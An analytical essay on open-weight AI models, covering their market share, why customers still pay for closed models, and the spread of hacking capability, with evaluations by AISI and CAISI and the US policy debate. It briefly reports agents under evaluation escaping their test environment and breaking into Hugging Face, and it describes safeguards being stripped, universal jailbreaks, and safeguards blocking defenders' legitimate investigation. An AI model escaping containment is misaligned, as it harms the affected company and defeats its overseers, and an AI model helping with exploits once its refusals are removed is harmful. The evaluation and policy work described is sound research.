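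Open-weight models have since gained share on OpenRouter. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that these models had reached about a third of its tokens by late 2025. They think this was real production use, because the increases lasted beyond the first weeks after a model's release. By July 2026 the share was 69%, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, counting only models identified as open or closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

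If open-weight models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, as they did in Nagle and Yue's sample, their 69% share of tokens would account for only about a quarter of spending. The true share of spending could be higher, because on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the top closed model, and DeepSeek had just raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6.

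Generalising from OpenRouter is also risky. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for models sold by the token. Its customers spent about $49 million there over 14 weeks in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic alone was earning well over $1 billion a quarter. The records leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run models on their own machines, the use that most excited Sernau. Nagle and Yue think that people who sign up for a service built around switching are more open to alternatives than most. The platform also has an unusual mix of uses. Aubakirova and colleagues were struck by the popularity of creative roleplay, which in their categories included adult material. One would expect usage restrictions to drive these customers away, so the popularity of roleplay fits Sernau's reasoning, but it is weak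 evidence of what a bank or a hospital will buy.

Many of the people publishing these figures have a stake in the results. OpenRouter employees wrote the 2025 usage study with staff of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenRouter. Tunguz is an investor, Mozilla campaigns for open source, and Nagle works at both the Linux Foundation and MIT. Nagle and Yue's main finding is that people use open models surprisingly little. An advocate of open models might not want that finding, but it does support the argument that people should use them more.

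There are signs of growth elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI had sold through its developer service at the end of March, though the two figures are months apart. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But those percentages give an occasional experiment the same weight as a product with a million customers, and open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

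Open-weight models have taken a large share of the work in at least one part of the market, while spending on closed models has grown about as fast as any business ever has. Both could happen because the market is expanding so quickly. Sernau treated the two kinds of model as substitutes, but many developers evidently use them for different jobs.

### Why customers still pay

The simplest explanation is that the closed models are better at difficult work. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on a test of professional tasks, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. An extra dollar or two per million tokens matters little to a law firm if the cheaper model makes mistakes that a lawyer has to find.

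This cannot be the whole explanation, because customers often paid more for models that did worse on the tests. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% against 67%) and programming (52% against 46%) at less than a tenth of the price, but customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed ones with similar prices and scores, though the result was not statistically significant in the versions of the analysis that let the effect of openness vary with the scores. They calculated that the market could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better.

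That last number deserves some scepticism, because it is based on the assumptions that the whole market resembles OpenRouter and that benchmarks measure what customers need. If developers of open-weight models train more aggressively towards public tests, as Epoch AI believes, some of those models that scored better were not better in practice. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this problem, and add that customers could have got part of the saving by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

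The product around the model also matters. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a tool in which its models write and run software, and OpenAI sells a similar one. Anthropic's was better in late 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues think this is why people found Claude Opus 4.5 more pleasant to use than GPT-5.2 despite its lower scores. Closed developers also tend to include security certifications and privacy guarantees by default, while customers of open models often have to arrange these themselves. In Mozilla's survey, more developers complained about infrastructure costs (27%) and security or compliance (26%) than about the models' performance (17%).

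Switching also takes work, because a company may have spent months adjusting its prompts to one model and has to test everything again with another. Companies find it easier to trust a large supplier, which they can sue if something goes wrong, and a manager who chooses OpenAI is unlikely to be blamed for the choice. Nagle and Yue met companies that wrongly believed a Chinese model would send their data to China even if it ran on their own computers. Such mistakes should become less common with time, so some of the closed developers' advantage may be temporary.

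### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Sernau picked Meta as the one clear winner, and that looked right until about the end of 2024. Mark Zuckerberg explained in July of that year that Meta could give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and developers had alternatives. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, Alibaba's 5.6 trillion and Meta's 4.0 trillion. In 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

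The outside developers whose free labour Sernau described had moved to better models. TNG, a German consulting firm that combines the weights of different DeepSeek releases, was one of the ten most used developers of open models in that period, and its models accounted for 1.1 trillion tokens. Its method is close to the tinkering that the memo celebrated. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are also building products on top of Chinese open models.

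Meta's change of course also shows how much the supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies' plans. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. Companies that release open models must therefore expect later benefits, such as influence over what others build, and they can stop releasing them if those benefits don't arrive. Chinese developers may also receive state support, though Artzi warns that outsiders can hardly tell how much.

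Google and OpenAI took the memo's advice in part. Google published the weights of its small Gemma models in February 2024, and OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, in sizes of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both kept their strongest models closed. Neither release gave its owner control of the platform that others build on, which was the point of the advice. OpenAI's open models processed 1.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter up to November 2025, despite being available for less than four months, and Google's processed 0.8 trillion.

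Google did much better with its closed models than Sernau expected. He wrote that the company should not expect to catch up with open source, but by November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro held the overall record on Epoch AI's index. Google also received more requests on OpenRouter than any other developer for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek passed it on 3 August 2026.

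## What did the memo imply for the spread of dangerous capabilities?

Sernau counted responsible release among the problems that events outside Google had overtaken. He called it "obviated" rather than solved, because whole websites already offered image models without restrictions and he expected text models to follow soon. He thought no one could control how people used models when they had free ones to choose from.

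The spread of open models posed little danger in 2023, when Open Assistant answered a question about bombs with vague, general steps. By July 2026, an open-weight model had taken over a small simulated company network without human help. Most of the evidence since 2023 is about hacking, so it is a poor guide to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

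A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model, filter their requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses as people find them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of this depends on requests passing through the developer's own service. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them, share them and run them on a private machine, and nobody can recall the copies. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

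Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike developers of open-weight models, xAI and Google can fix these for all their users at once.

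Some open-weight models will help with dangerous tasks after little or no tampering. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the June 2026 model with its trained refusals intact. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

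CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding is evidence that the model's refusals are weak, but it does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

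AISI's July study used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

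The other test was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each dependent on the earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI put the time lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro does not quite fit the newer range. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was released.

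The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but V4-Pro would still be much cheaper even after a fivefold increase. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a cheaper model may not need the best one.

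The simulated network had no human defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI used fewer networks than short tasks and treats the longer lag on the networks as weaker evidence. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

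CAISI reached a similar result with different tests, rating GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Overall, it rated the model on par with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was somewhat closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Neither comparison shows whether open-weight models can keep up with a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives some idea of what followed. It presents a model with 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives credit for each stage on the way to full control.

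| Model | Date | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | open | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | open | 54.4% | Z.ai |

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks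 by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on Z.ai's next model, takes Kimi K3's failure to run code as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's results make that less convincing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3 and reported that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score. That figure is Z.ai's own, but the scores it reported for GLM-5.2 (24.4%) and Kimi K3 (32.2%) almost exactly match those from the two governments' joint test.

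On ExploitBench, an open-weight developer had nearly matched Mythos Preview within about four months. Closed models had improved again by then, and in Z.ai's own comparison the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 78.0% and 76.5%. GLM-5.3 did slightly better than both on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws but not whether it can fully exploit them.

Epoch AI's estimate is more cautious. In October 2026, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This figure is probably the better guide, because it rests on a whole index and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. The figure also means the narrowing AISI saw between 2025 and June 2026 may not have continued.

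### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a November 2023 paper by Pilz, Lennart Heim and Brown, had set out the reasoning behind this. As the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls, more developers can afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. The developers with the most computing power can use the same savings to train more capable models, which it calls the performance effect. Leaders can therefore stay ahead while their old abilities spread to everyone else, and they will tend to meet new dangers first. Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted those leaders to test for such dangers and share what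 they found, and governments to prepare for a world in which the abilities are widely available.

Sernau recognized the access effect but largely overlooked the performance effect. His claim that control is a fiction holds, at least in hacking, for abilities that closed models reached more than about half a year ago. But a handful of companies can still restrict the newest abilities for a short time, and the value of doing so depends on what others do in the meantime.

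Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code for a security fix before all users have received the update, and an attacker who understands the fix can work out the flaw behind it. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working alone, had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests differ too much to compare success rates. Still, Anthropic's results gave browser makers a clear warning to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

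Many organisations cannot react so quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Four months is also little use to a defender who lacks either access to the best closed models or the staff to act on what those models find.

The lag may be shorter for an attacker than these figures suggest. AISI and CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and ordinary customers do not get those versions. A criminal may prefer a slightly older model that will help to a better one that usually refuses. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

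### Who decides what spreads

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use it, but only a few companies can train such a model. Each company decides whether and when to publish, and a government can try to persuade them to wait, which it could not have done with thousands of volunteers.

GLM-5.3 complicates this a little, because Z.ai made it entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another organisation could in principle have done the same. It would have needed enough computing power to train a model with 753 billion parameters, and more simulated workplaces for the model to practise in than Z.ai's developers could build by hand. A government could perhaps manage that.

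Z.ai's handling of the GLM-5.3 release shows that a developer can choose to slow the spread. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, test and strengthen the safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model for such work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, almost seven times what the best gaming card has, but an attacker can rent suitable machines.

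A two-week delay is short compared with a lag of about half a year, and people can remove any safeguards Z.ai strengthened in that time. The partners' head start was probably more useful. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. A longer delay would have given the owners of the affected software more time to fix them.

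### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, offers a more careful counterpart to Sernau's point about free alternatives. It argues that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and closed models. The paper found that research at the time was too limited to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse.

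By that standard, publishing a model no better than those already free adds little danger, and to that extent Sernau was right. His argument does not cover a model with no free equivalent, and GLM-5.3 had none in hacking when Z.ai published it. The standard is also harder to apply when releases come quickly, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. By Z.ai's figures, Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3. Judging each release only against the one before would miss the total rise of 30 points in about ten weeks.

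Known cases of misuse involve closed models as well as open ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI to plan attacks, and that the models were mostly closed.

Defenders also use open-weight models, sometimes because closed models refuse their requests. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published weights. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A request to analyse an attack can resemble a request to carry one out, so strict safeguards will block some of both. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can later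 stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Delangue's company depends on open models, but the incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else controls.

Open weights also have more ordinary benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to the weights.

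### The dispute in Washington

American officials have argued about Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025. That year the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived them.

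David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that days later more than 20 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly. The companies warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Both sides have money at stake, since cheap open models take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who hosts one.

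The administration supported open weights in general but accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale cases.

On 4 August, White House officials showed AI companies a voluntary framework under which the government tests advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Some early accounts said only that it did not cover open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework, which the White House has not published, defines a covered model as closed and explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might still bring open-weight models into the review later if their abilities improve sharply.

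The exclusion is backwards on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that its developer cannot fix or withdraw afterwards. It may make little difference for now, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would have little reason to volunteer. CAISI can also test any published model without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but that is too late to prevent the release.

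Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, open or closed, for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and allowing only models that pass to enter the American market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for tests of all powerful models, while saying that open ones potentially present a higher risk. Control over market access gives the government some influence over companies that want American customers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights from a server abroad. Sanctions for distillation would not stop this either. They might slow the development of the next model, but they would leave every existing copy in use. American courts might also treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any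 licensing scheme from the start.

In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but this was too definite because sanctions were still possible. The same month, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical barriers to distillation and support for American competitors.
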